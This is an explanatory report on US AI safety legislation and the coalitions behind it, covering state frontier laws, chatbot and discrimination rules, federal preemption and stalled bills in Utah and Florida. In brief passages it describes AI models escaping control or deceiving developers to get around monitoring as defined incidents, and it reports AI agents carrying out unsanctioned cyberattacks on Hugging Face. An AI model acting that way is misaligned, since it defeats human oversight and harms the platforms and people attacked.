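# Coalitions behind AI safety legislation in the United States and whether they last

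## What AI safety laws ask for and who can pass or block them

AI safety legislation in the United States consists mostly of state laws that place duties on companies that build or run AI systems. Congress has passed laws on narrow issues, such as fake sexual images, but no general AI law. Each bill has a coalition, meaning the people and groups who back it, even if their reasons differ. A legislator worried about engineered pandemics may vote the same way as a colleague whose main concern is keeping the federal government out of state affairs.

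### Kinds of AI law

Frontier safety laws apply to developers of the most capable AI models and aim at severe or catastrophic harm. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

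SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), regulates programs that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

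Laws on algorithmic discrimination cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home and disadvantages people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024 that gave companies a duty to prevent such discrimination, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that dropped the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must instead document their automated tools and tell people when a tool materially influences an important decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

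Congress has acted on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, bans sharing intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue for up to $250,000, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*. The Senate passed it in January 2026, and a tracker published in August by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed no later step.

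The fifth kind concerns data centres, the buildings full of servers that AI runs on. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to stop permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. The Rockefeller Institute of Government reports that she supported a temporary moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project already under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

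"Safety" means something different in each of these debates. One teenager's suicide after months of talking with a chatbot falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, and SB 243 doesn't address weapons or cyberattacks. In Colorado the concern was unfair treatment by an employer or a bank. Defenders of Maine's bill spoke of electricity customers, the grid and the environment. A legislator's vote on one kind of law is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote on another.

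### The three frontier safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws with nearly identical definitions. All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what results would count as dangerous, what precautions it then takes and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting "critical safety incidents", such as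 a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

The laws differ mainly in deadlines, enforcement and outside checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
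| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Company must file a disclosure statement and pay fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

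New York's version creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Under the published text (New York State Senate, 2026), large developers pay the office's costs, and the office can write rules and add reporting requirements. New York officials can therefore extend the law without a new vote.

Illinois went further on outside checks. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted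 copy of the report. Because the audit concerns compliance, a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

None of the three laws lets an official reject a model as too dangerous. Developers set their own risk thresholds, and the state can punish them for hiding, misdescribing or not following those thresholds. The fines are small relative to the companies' size, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, whereas SB 243 lets injured users sue.

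### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can override state law on the same subject. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. The most important consequence for AI is that state law is not preempted where there is no federal law (Rubenstein, *Federalism & Algorithms*, 2025). Until Congress acts, states are largely free to regulate, within constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce.

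Preemption matters so much to AI companies because a few states can set terms for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three frontier laws are already a de facto national standard, since developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else. A single federal statute could replace that standard with a stronger or weaker one, or remove it entirely. Congress could also impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on states making or enforcing AI laws.

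President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold federal broadband money and other grants. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that by mid-June the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld funds under the order. States had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before.

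The state laws include provisions for federal action. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Regulators in California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. In Illinois, a federal substitute must include independent audits as well. California and Illinois also preempt local regulation. California overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

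### Who can stop a bill in a state

A state bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, and then past the governor. A party that holds the governorship and both chambers has a trifecta and can, in principle, pass a bill without the other party's help. Democrats had trifectas in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws.

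A trifecta does not guarantee passage, because single officials such as speakers, committee chairs and governors can stop a bill. Maine also had a Democratic trifecta, and nearly every Democratic legislator supported the data-centre bill, but Governor Mills vetoed it. Supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Florida had a Republican trifecta, and Governor Ron DeSantis asked for a law with parental controls on companion chatbots, but the state House under Speaker Daniel Perez refused to advance it. According to Levy, Perez said this was because Trump wanted AI regulation left to the federal government.

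Governors can also change what a law contains. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Their report led to SB 53, which California Assembly staff described as much narrower than SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough specificity, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Polis pushed to weaken Colorado's discrimination law. Newsom, Hochul, Polis and Mills all belong to the party that controlled their legislatures, so the decisive resistance in these cases came from inside the majority.

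A roll call, which records how each legislator voted, is an incomplete guide to legislators' opinions. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the California Senate's final roll call on SB 53 as 29 to 8, with three members absent. The text already reflected Newsom's earlier veto, and the tally doesn't show how many of the 29 would have supported a stronger bill. When a speaker or committee chair keeps a bill from reaching the floor, most members never have to take a recorded position on it.

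### Why Congress legislates through packages

Ordinary bills are harder to pass in the US Senate than in most state chambers. Senators can prolong debate on a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress that met in 2025 and 2026, so an AI bill that all of them supported still needed seven more votes to end debate.

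Budget reconciliation is one way around the filibuster. Congress created the procedure in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget plan. Senate debate on a reconciliation bill has a time limit, so a simple majority can pass it, but its contents must concern the budget. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy aim, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Anyone who wants to pass an AI rule this way must therefore tie it to money. In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tied it to broadband funds, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

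Sponsors of a measure that would never get floor time alone try to attach it to the annual defence bill or a large spending bill. The defence bill is still subject to the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to oppose military pay and equipment over one unrelated clause. Members are similarly reluctant to vote down large spending bills because doing so can shut down the government.

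Congress usually votes on AI provisions as part of a package, a bill or amendment that puts several issues to a single yes-or-no vote. It much less often holds a single-issue vote, on one AI provision with nothing else attached. Even packages that deal only with AI can combine largely unrelated provisions. Packages must also get past more groups that can block them, such as committees. A bipartisan AI package from Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, before the House in 2026, fell under several committees, and PYMNTS (2026) reported that each would have to consider and vote on its own part.

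### The people around the bills

Safety advocacy groups propose bills and lobby for them. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's SB 53, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. AI companies lobby for rules they can accept and against others, and in September 2026 OpenAI was publicly and privately pressing Congress to act, according to IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association. The White House wants Congress to override state laws that conflict with the administration's approach. It has also intervened in state capitols, and a frontier bill in Utah stalled after it sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed". State legislators write most of the laws and borrow heavily from one another, as Illinois did from California and New York. State attorneys general enforce the frontier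 laws and would lose some of that authority if Congress preempted those laws.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously. A majority that large can include people who fear a catastrophe, people who distrust large technology companies and people who object to orders from Washington. One law can satisfy them all for a while, but the coalition may not last if their different reasons later lead them to want different laws.

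## How AI bills become attached to older political issues

When the first AI bills reached state legislatures, neither party had a settled position on AI, but legislators already had positions on policing, insurance, racial discrimination and the size of government. If a bill ties AI to one of those subjects, legislators can vote on it much as they usually vote on that subject, and AI starts to become a partisan issue.

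Political scientists call the slow version of this process issue evolution. In the standard account, party leaders take positions first and voters follow, as happened with race after 1964. Saunders, a political scientist, argues in *AIPolitics 18* that voters also moved to whichever party matched the views they already held. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what makes legislators treat a particular AI bill as a party matter, which is an earlier step in the process.

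### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and her co-authors identify four features of a bill that can trigger party loyalties, one of which is how sponsors define the problem. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* describes how people have presented AI as an economic, a geopolitical and an ethical question. Both parties have a ready answer if a sponsor says that AI makes racial discrimination worse, but neither does if the sponsor says that AI creates a new problem, such as decisions that nobody can inspect.

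The policy tool a bill uses also matters. A legislator who accepts that companies should disclose their use of AI may still oppose creating a new regulator or requiring companies to report data to the state. Legislators take cues from witnesses too. Members of both parties may listen to a computer scientist, but a hearing with civil-rights groups on one side and trade associations on the other resembles many earlier political fights.

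Finally, a bill has to be placed in some policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice, and it tends to pick up the allies and opponents already there. Political scientists call the officials, committees, interest groups and habitual arguments around such a subject a "policy subsystem."

Sponsors have some choice over which older issue to attach an AI bill to, because AI touches many policy areas without belonging to any one of them. A bill on hiring software could be a labour bill, a civil-rights bill or a privacy bill. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing the most favourable policy area "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which advocates look for the most favourable court, committee or level of government, except that here they choose how to define the issue.

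### Laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues counted 19 laws specifically about AI that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most set up research groups, built government expertise or encouraged the technology. Six regulated its use, and the researchers examined five of those by reading the testimony, debates and votes. They left out the sixth, a facial recognition law in Alabama, partly because they couldn't get enough of its records.

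Idaho's law concerns pretrial risk assessment tools, which help judges set bail by scoring how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* reports that Republican Greg Chaney and Democrat Cherie Buckner-Webb launched the bill as a measure against racial bias. The original text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) banned every tool until testing showed it to be "free of bias". A tool had to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with errors balanced between them.

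Opponents in committee disputed that the tools were biased. An association of criminal defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would make it harder to reform. Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, recalled that users of the tools "basically admitted" the tools were likely to be biased, so the bias test would have eliminated them. He and his colleagues dropped the test and kept the transparency rules. Under the Idaho Legislature's final text, the public can inspect the data and documents behind a tool, defendants can review how their own scores were calculated, and builders can't use trade secrecy to withhold the material in court. The House passed the bill 66 to 2 and the Senate 33 to 0, and the House then approved the final version 60 to 0 (Plural Policy, *H 118*, 2019).

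The bail insurance industry also backed the bill. Bail insurers make money when defendants need a bond to leave jail, and they stood to lose business if judges released more people based on a score. Jeff Clayton, who ran their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting and amending the bill, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Chaney's article presents the draft as his own and does not mention the insurers.

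The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed the bill because of concerns about racial bias. In committee, an ACLU representative also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it was now less about crime and more about government software in general. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019) scored the bill for a conservative index of Idaho legislation and gave it a point for government transparency.

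The first Illinois law made few demands on employers. Those who used AI to analyse video interviews had to notify applicants, explain how the system worked and get their consent. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019) shows that the Senate passed it 58 to 0, with all 19 Republicans in favour. In one House committee, two of the three witnesses who registered support represented the Chamber of Commerce. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report applicants' race and ethnicity to a state department, which would look for signs of bias.

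Some Republicans now objected to the burden on business, but Representative Wheeler, also a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water". The votes were 112 to 5 in the House and 43 to 11 in the Senate (Plural Policy, *HB 53*, 2021). Jacobson and colleagues call this an emerging partisan divide. That is fair for the Senate, but the House passed the amendment on its consent calendar, which is meant for uncontroversial bills.

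Colorado's 2021 insurance law produced the clearest partisan fight. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The argument was about racial discrimination and whether the market or the government should deal with it. The House passed the bill 41 to 23, and the Senate gave final approval 19 to 13.

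Jacobson and colleagues describe the law as relying on self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. But the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), describes a stronger law that bans unfair discrimination by insurers, requires them to assess their models for it and lets the insurance commissioner investigate. The policy tool may therefore have done more to divide the parties than the study suggests.

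A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition, and several vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for the new bill. Six academics supported the restrictions. The two opposing witnesses came from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, and Clearview AI, a young company that sold facial recognition software and had little lobbying experience. Police were divided, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause on buying more of the software. The bill also covered schools, so the debate was only partly the usual argument about crime.

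The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) shows that the law banned new contracts only for schools, although the study says it paused purchases by police too. The law restricted how police use facial recognition. For instance, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause. The bill passed 53 to 12 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, where LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows seven Republicans voting for it and seven against.

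The two Colorado laws differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area. One regulated private insurers, and the other mostly regulated government bodies. Comparing them can't show which of these differences changed Republican votes. The study also covers only bills that became law. Party conflict may have stopped others from passing, especially where no party had a trifecta, so the study's cases probably make cooperation look easier than it was.

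### What legislators said before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey on AI policy to 7,355 state legislators. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had completed it, or about 2 percent. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, while Democrats made up 33 percent, compared with 45 percent of all state legislators. Respondents may also have been more interested in AI policy than their colleagues.

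Sixty-five percent of the respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Support for regulating now did not differ significantly between the parties, but that is weak evidence that they agreed, because a real gap of 15 points could easily go undetected in a sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

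Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what government should do. Formal regulation was preferred by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, while 53 percent of Republicans preferred that government monitor companies and offer incentives. Republicans were also 31 points less supportive of building government's capacity and expertise in AI. The survey found no significant partisan gap on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, but only 45 percent of all respondents supported this.

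Answers about particular uses followed older political divisions. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. The figures for autonomous weapons were 65 and 29 percent. The parties were three points apart on self-driving cars. Asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties placed academics second on ethical and social questions.

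The survey and the five laws predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The survey questions dealt with uses such as policing, hiring and online recommendations, and none of the laws concerned catastrophic risk. The survey shows what legislators thought before most of them had used a chatbot or been lobbied by a frontier AI developer.

### Pseudo-consensus

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a pseudo-consensus, in which legislators agreed on a mild measure but disagreed about stronger ones. A Republican might support notice to job applicants because it costs employers little and implies that the state accepts their use of AI. A Democrat might support the same bill as a first step, or because nothing stronger could pass. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried in 2019 that notice alone would give employers cover without stopping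 discrimination.

If this is right, a stronger bill on the same subject should break up the majority. The 2021 amendment in Illinois fits this prediction at least mildly, but an Illinois law passed after the study period fits less well. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* (2024), the House voted 106 to 0 to stop employers from using race or zip code to reject applicants through predictive software. The Senate then rewrote the bill to make it a civil-rights violation to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in employment, or to use AI without telling employees. The Senate passed this version 57 to 0, and the House accepted it 100 to 15.

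In 2021, eleven Illinois senators opposed a requirement to report figures on race, but three years later none voted against a ban on discriminatory AI in employment. The sponsors presented the two bills differently, which may have helped the second. For the first, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances* put racial bias in its headline. For the second, Senator Cervantes' *Cervantes moves legislation to protect workers from discriminatory use of AI* described workers losing their livelihoods with no human involved. Still, the ban drew 15 votes against it in the House, only after the Senate had strengthened the text, as one would expect from a pseudo-consensus.

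Colorado's record on facial recognition is also mixed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) shows that the Senate voted 33 to 1 in March 2025 to extend the limits on schools' use of the technology. According to the Security Industry Association's *New Colorado Bill Approves Use of Facial Recognition Technology for School Security* (2025), the original draft would have banned it in schools. School officials and the association's members objected, and the law that Governor Polis signed allows new contracts for certain authorised uses. The vote is therefore weak evidence that both parties would have supported a full ban. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced before it took effect, is a clearer case of a strong duty losing support, though some of the pressure came from Polis, a Democrat.

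On this evidence, a large majority for a disclosure rule is a poor predictor of support for a later ban or a duty with penalties. Some of these stronger bills lost part of the earlier majority, and others kept nearly all of it.

### Changes since the early laws

Jacobson and colleagues think the period of easy cooperation may be ending. AI developers sent two witnesses to Colorado in 2022 and lost, but they now lobby in a more coordinated way. Industries that may want regulation because AI threatens them will adapt or disappear. Risks that once seemed vague feel more concrete, so legislators have less reason to defer to academics. They also cite growing party differences in public opinion and Vice President Vance's statement at a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

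Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to become partisan as trade and immigration did, by activating existing divisions. That had not happened on a large scale among voters by early 2026. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and started from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. An opinion article in City Journal describes divisions within each camp. On the right, some see AI as a source of growth, while others oppose it out of concern for children and distrust of large technology companies.

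Legislators may divide along party lines before voters do, and statistical studies of roll calls can test that better than a comparison of five laws can. But Illinois's 2026 frontier AI law, which requires yearly audits, passed almost unanimously, and that is hard to reconcile with a simple account of growing party conflict. The bill possibly met little opposition because catastrophic risk from AI models did not belong to an older policy area with established opponents.

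### Shared beliefs and shared interests

Coalitions can form around beliefs or interests, and the difference affects how long they might last. In the 1980s, the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed an influential theory of coalitions based on beliefs, called the advocacy coalition framework. In the classic form that Weible and Henry summarise in *Advocacy Coalitions*, a coalition consists of varied people and organisations who hold similar beliefs and coordinate their political work over a long time. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) distinguish three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as the importance of individual liberty. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one area, for example by holding that government should stay out of insurance pricing. Secondary beliefs are narrower, such as a view on which insurers a testing rule should exempt.

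Coalitions with shared core beliefs can survive large shocks. Markard et al. (2015) found that Swiss energy coalitions stayed largely stable after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, although beliefs within them became more varied. But Sabatier designed his framework for established policy areas, and Ingold, Wiget and colleagues question in *New issues on the agenda* whether core beliefs hold coalitions together in the same way on new issues. Supporters of Idaho's risk assessment law needed to agree only that the tools should be open to inspection.

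The economist Bruce Yandle described the second kind of coalition in 1983. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* was the restriction of alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it brought them customers. Idaho's bill similarly had the support of the ACLU, which objected to racial bias, and of bail insurers, which had a business to protect.

Sabatier's theory gives little reason to expect such an alliance to last, because the allies share so few beliefs. Yandle was more optimistic. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he argued that social regulation lasts when one group with a moral case and another with an economic interest both demand it. The two groups can disagree about everything else as long as the law still serves them both. Bail insurers would have much less reason to defend Idaho's law if they found a way to profit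 from risk scores.

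## States' rights and fiscal conservatism

Some people defend state AI laws because they care about who makes the rules, without having a strong view about how dangerous AI is. Others judge an AI bill mainly by what it would cost taxpayers, businesses or electricity customers. Both concerns long predate AI and are most common among Republicans, though Democrats also use these arguments.

### State authority with little regulation

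The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Defenders of states' rights hold that state legislators are closer to the people a law affects, and that one state's mistake does not bind the other 49. Both parties can make this argument. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that a moratorium would have stopped legislatures from deciding how their own states' judges may use AI.

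Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has been a prominent defender of state authority over AI. "Regulation should be left to the states," he said in Washington in February 2026, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). He objected in particular to "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He and 16 other Republican governors also signed a letter against the 2025 moratorium. But he favors light regulation. He told Deseret News (2025) that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind, and he defended Utah's approach because it does not tell companies how to develop their models.

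States' rights and fiscal conservatism are compatible, because a state with the power to regulate can use it lightly or waive existing rules. Utah's AI office lets companies test products under customised oversight while officials study what rules the state might need (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, recommends a similar "regulatory sandbox". Its model act, as summarised by the Cato Institute, lets companies apply for agreements that reduce their regulatory burdens for a set period and number of users.

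The 2025 moratorium would have spared state laws that "facilitate" AI, so Utah might have kept its regulatory sandbox. But the state might have lost its rule that companies disclose when people are dealing with AI, and it would have lost the option of adding restrictions later. Someone can want to keep that option without planning to use it often.

Texas took a similar approach. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican sponsor of its 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that the state had concentrated on "things that we absolutely do not want artificial intelligence to do", such as making sexual material involving children, and had avoided legislating on what AI could do in theory. He also said in *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) that the law was well within the intent of the White House's framework.

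Consistent defenders of states' rights would let California keep SB 53 even if they would have voted against it in their own state. They would oppose a moratorium on state AI laws and most federal laws that replace state rules. They would also have reason to oppose federal licensing, in which a national agency must approve a powerful model before its release, because the agency would decide for all 50 states. A state could not permit a model the agency had refused, nor could it add its own requirements if the licence preempted state law. Safety advocates who ask Congress for licensing may therefore lose allies who helped them defend state laws.

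### Whether frontier models need one national rule

This principle is hard to apply to frontier models. A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, and the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would cross state borders. The federal government also has intelligence and military expertise that state officials lack. David Sacks, who worked on federal AI policy for Trump, argued that a patchwork of state rules would be too onerous for the industry.

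Defenders of states' rights can also make a version of this complaint. If developers follow California's rules everywhere, those rules affect people in Utah who cannot vote in California. But such effects alone do not make a law unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Congress can still decide that a national rule is better.

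The need for a national rule is a weak argument for a moratorium, which would stop state rules without replacing them. The Center for American Progress prefers a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. It cites the Clean Air Act, which let California adopt stricter vehicle standards. A floor doesn't fully meet the companies' objection, since they could still face different and stricter laws in 50 states. So far, though, the three state frontier laws are similar enough for one company to follow them all.

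Cox treats the development of models and their use by children as separate questions. In September 2026 he asked Congress for "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI", according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He wanted mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections, independent evaluations and a block on sales of key components to China. AI agents had recently carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Cox said the incident should be very concerning to everyone. His positions are compatible, but they give state frontier laws less protection than state rules on companion chatbots.

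### The December 2025 executive order

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order of December 11, 2025 relied mainly on litigation and federal money (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). In it, he complained that 50 sets of rules were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He also objected that Colorado's discrimination law might force models to produce false results.

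The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider challenging.

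States on the list could lose their remaining "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Non-deployment funds are for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. Those conditions might require a state without a conflicting AI law not to pass one, and a state with such a law to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

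Trump also asked two regulators to look for ways to override state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Finally, Trump told his advisers to write a preemption bill for Congress. The bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI, though it could include general reforms to building permits. The advisers could also exempt other subjects. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so they do not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the commerce secretary from listing one.

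The threat to withhold grants is legally uncertain. The Supreme Court allows Congress to put conditions on grants if they are clear, related to the purpose of the spending and not coercive. An agency generally needs authority from Congress to add new conditions. The order applied the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

Trump's earlier AI Action Plan had tried to accommodate states' rights. According to the Cato Institute, the plan promised to leave states free to adopt "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan also said that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with burdensome regulations. Under the executive order, federal officials decide which laws count as burdensome, so a state's freedom to regulate AI depends on their approval.

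### Utah's frontier bill

Events in Utah showed how far Republican legislators would defend state authority against a Republican president. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former technology sales manager at Google, sponsored HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill used the same computing threshold as the three frontier laws and put the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

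The bill addressed both catastrophic risk and child safety, and Fiefia emphasised child safety. He told colleagues about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, supported the bill, as did the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. A House committee voted 8 to 0 for the bill on January 27, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

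UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside on the floor, just days after the White House sent its one-sentence memo to the state Senate's majority leader. KUER dates the stall to the beginning of February, before the February 12 memo, but still concluded that the memo seemed to have worked. The newsletter Model Republic, in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, reported that White House officials had also urged Fiefia to drop the bill in several conversations over a few weeks.

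House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's Republican Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned national security but did not explain the concern when a reporter asked. The child-safety campaigners ParentsRISE! replied with a states' rights argument in a letter to state leaders, saying that "unelected officials in DC" had not earned the authority to kill the bill.

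HB 286 never received a vote of the full House and died when the session ended on March 6. Schultz remained open to some state regulation and promised to move ahead with Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which the House passed, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Republican leaders opposed regulating how companies develop AI because they thought it might drive developers abroad. Fiefia insisted that HB 286 did not do this, since companies would have written their own plans.

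The dispute did not hurt Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and by November he was senator-elect. Voters weigh many issues in a primary, so his win is weak evidence of what they thought about AI. He joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. He has said he supports a federal standard but that "my job is to protect my constituents". In March he told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to continue the next year, perhaps with a stronger bill.

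### DeSantis and the Florida House

Florida's bill failed despite having an even more powerful Republican backer. Governor Ron DeSantis asked for an "AI Bill of Rights", which became SB 482. It would have let parents control their children's use of companion chatbots, required chatbots to identify themselves and restricted the use of people's likenesses without permission. It would also have barred state agencies from contracts with AI companies tied to countries such as China.

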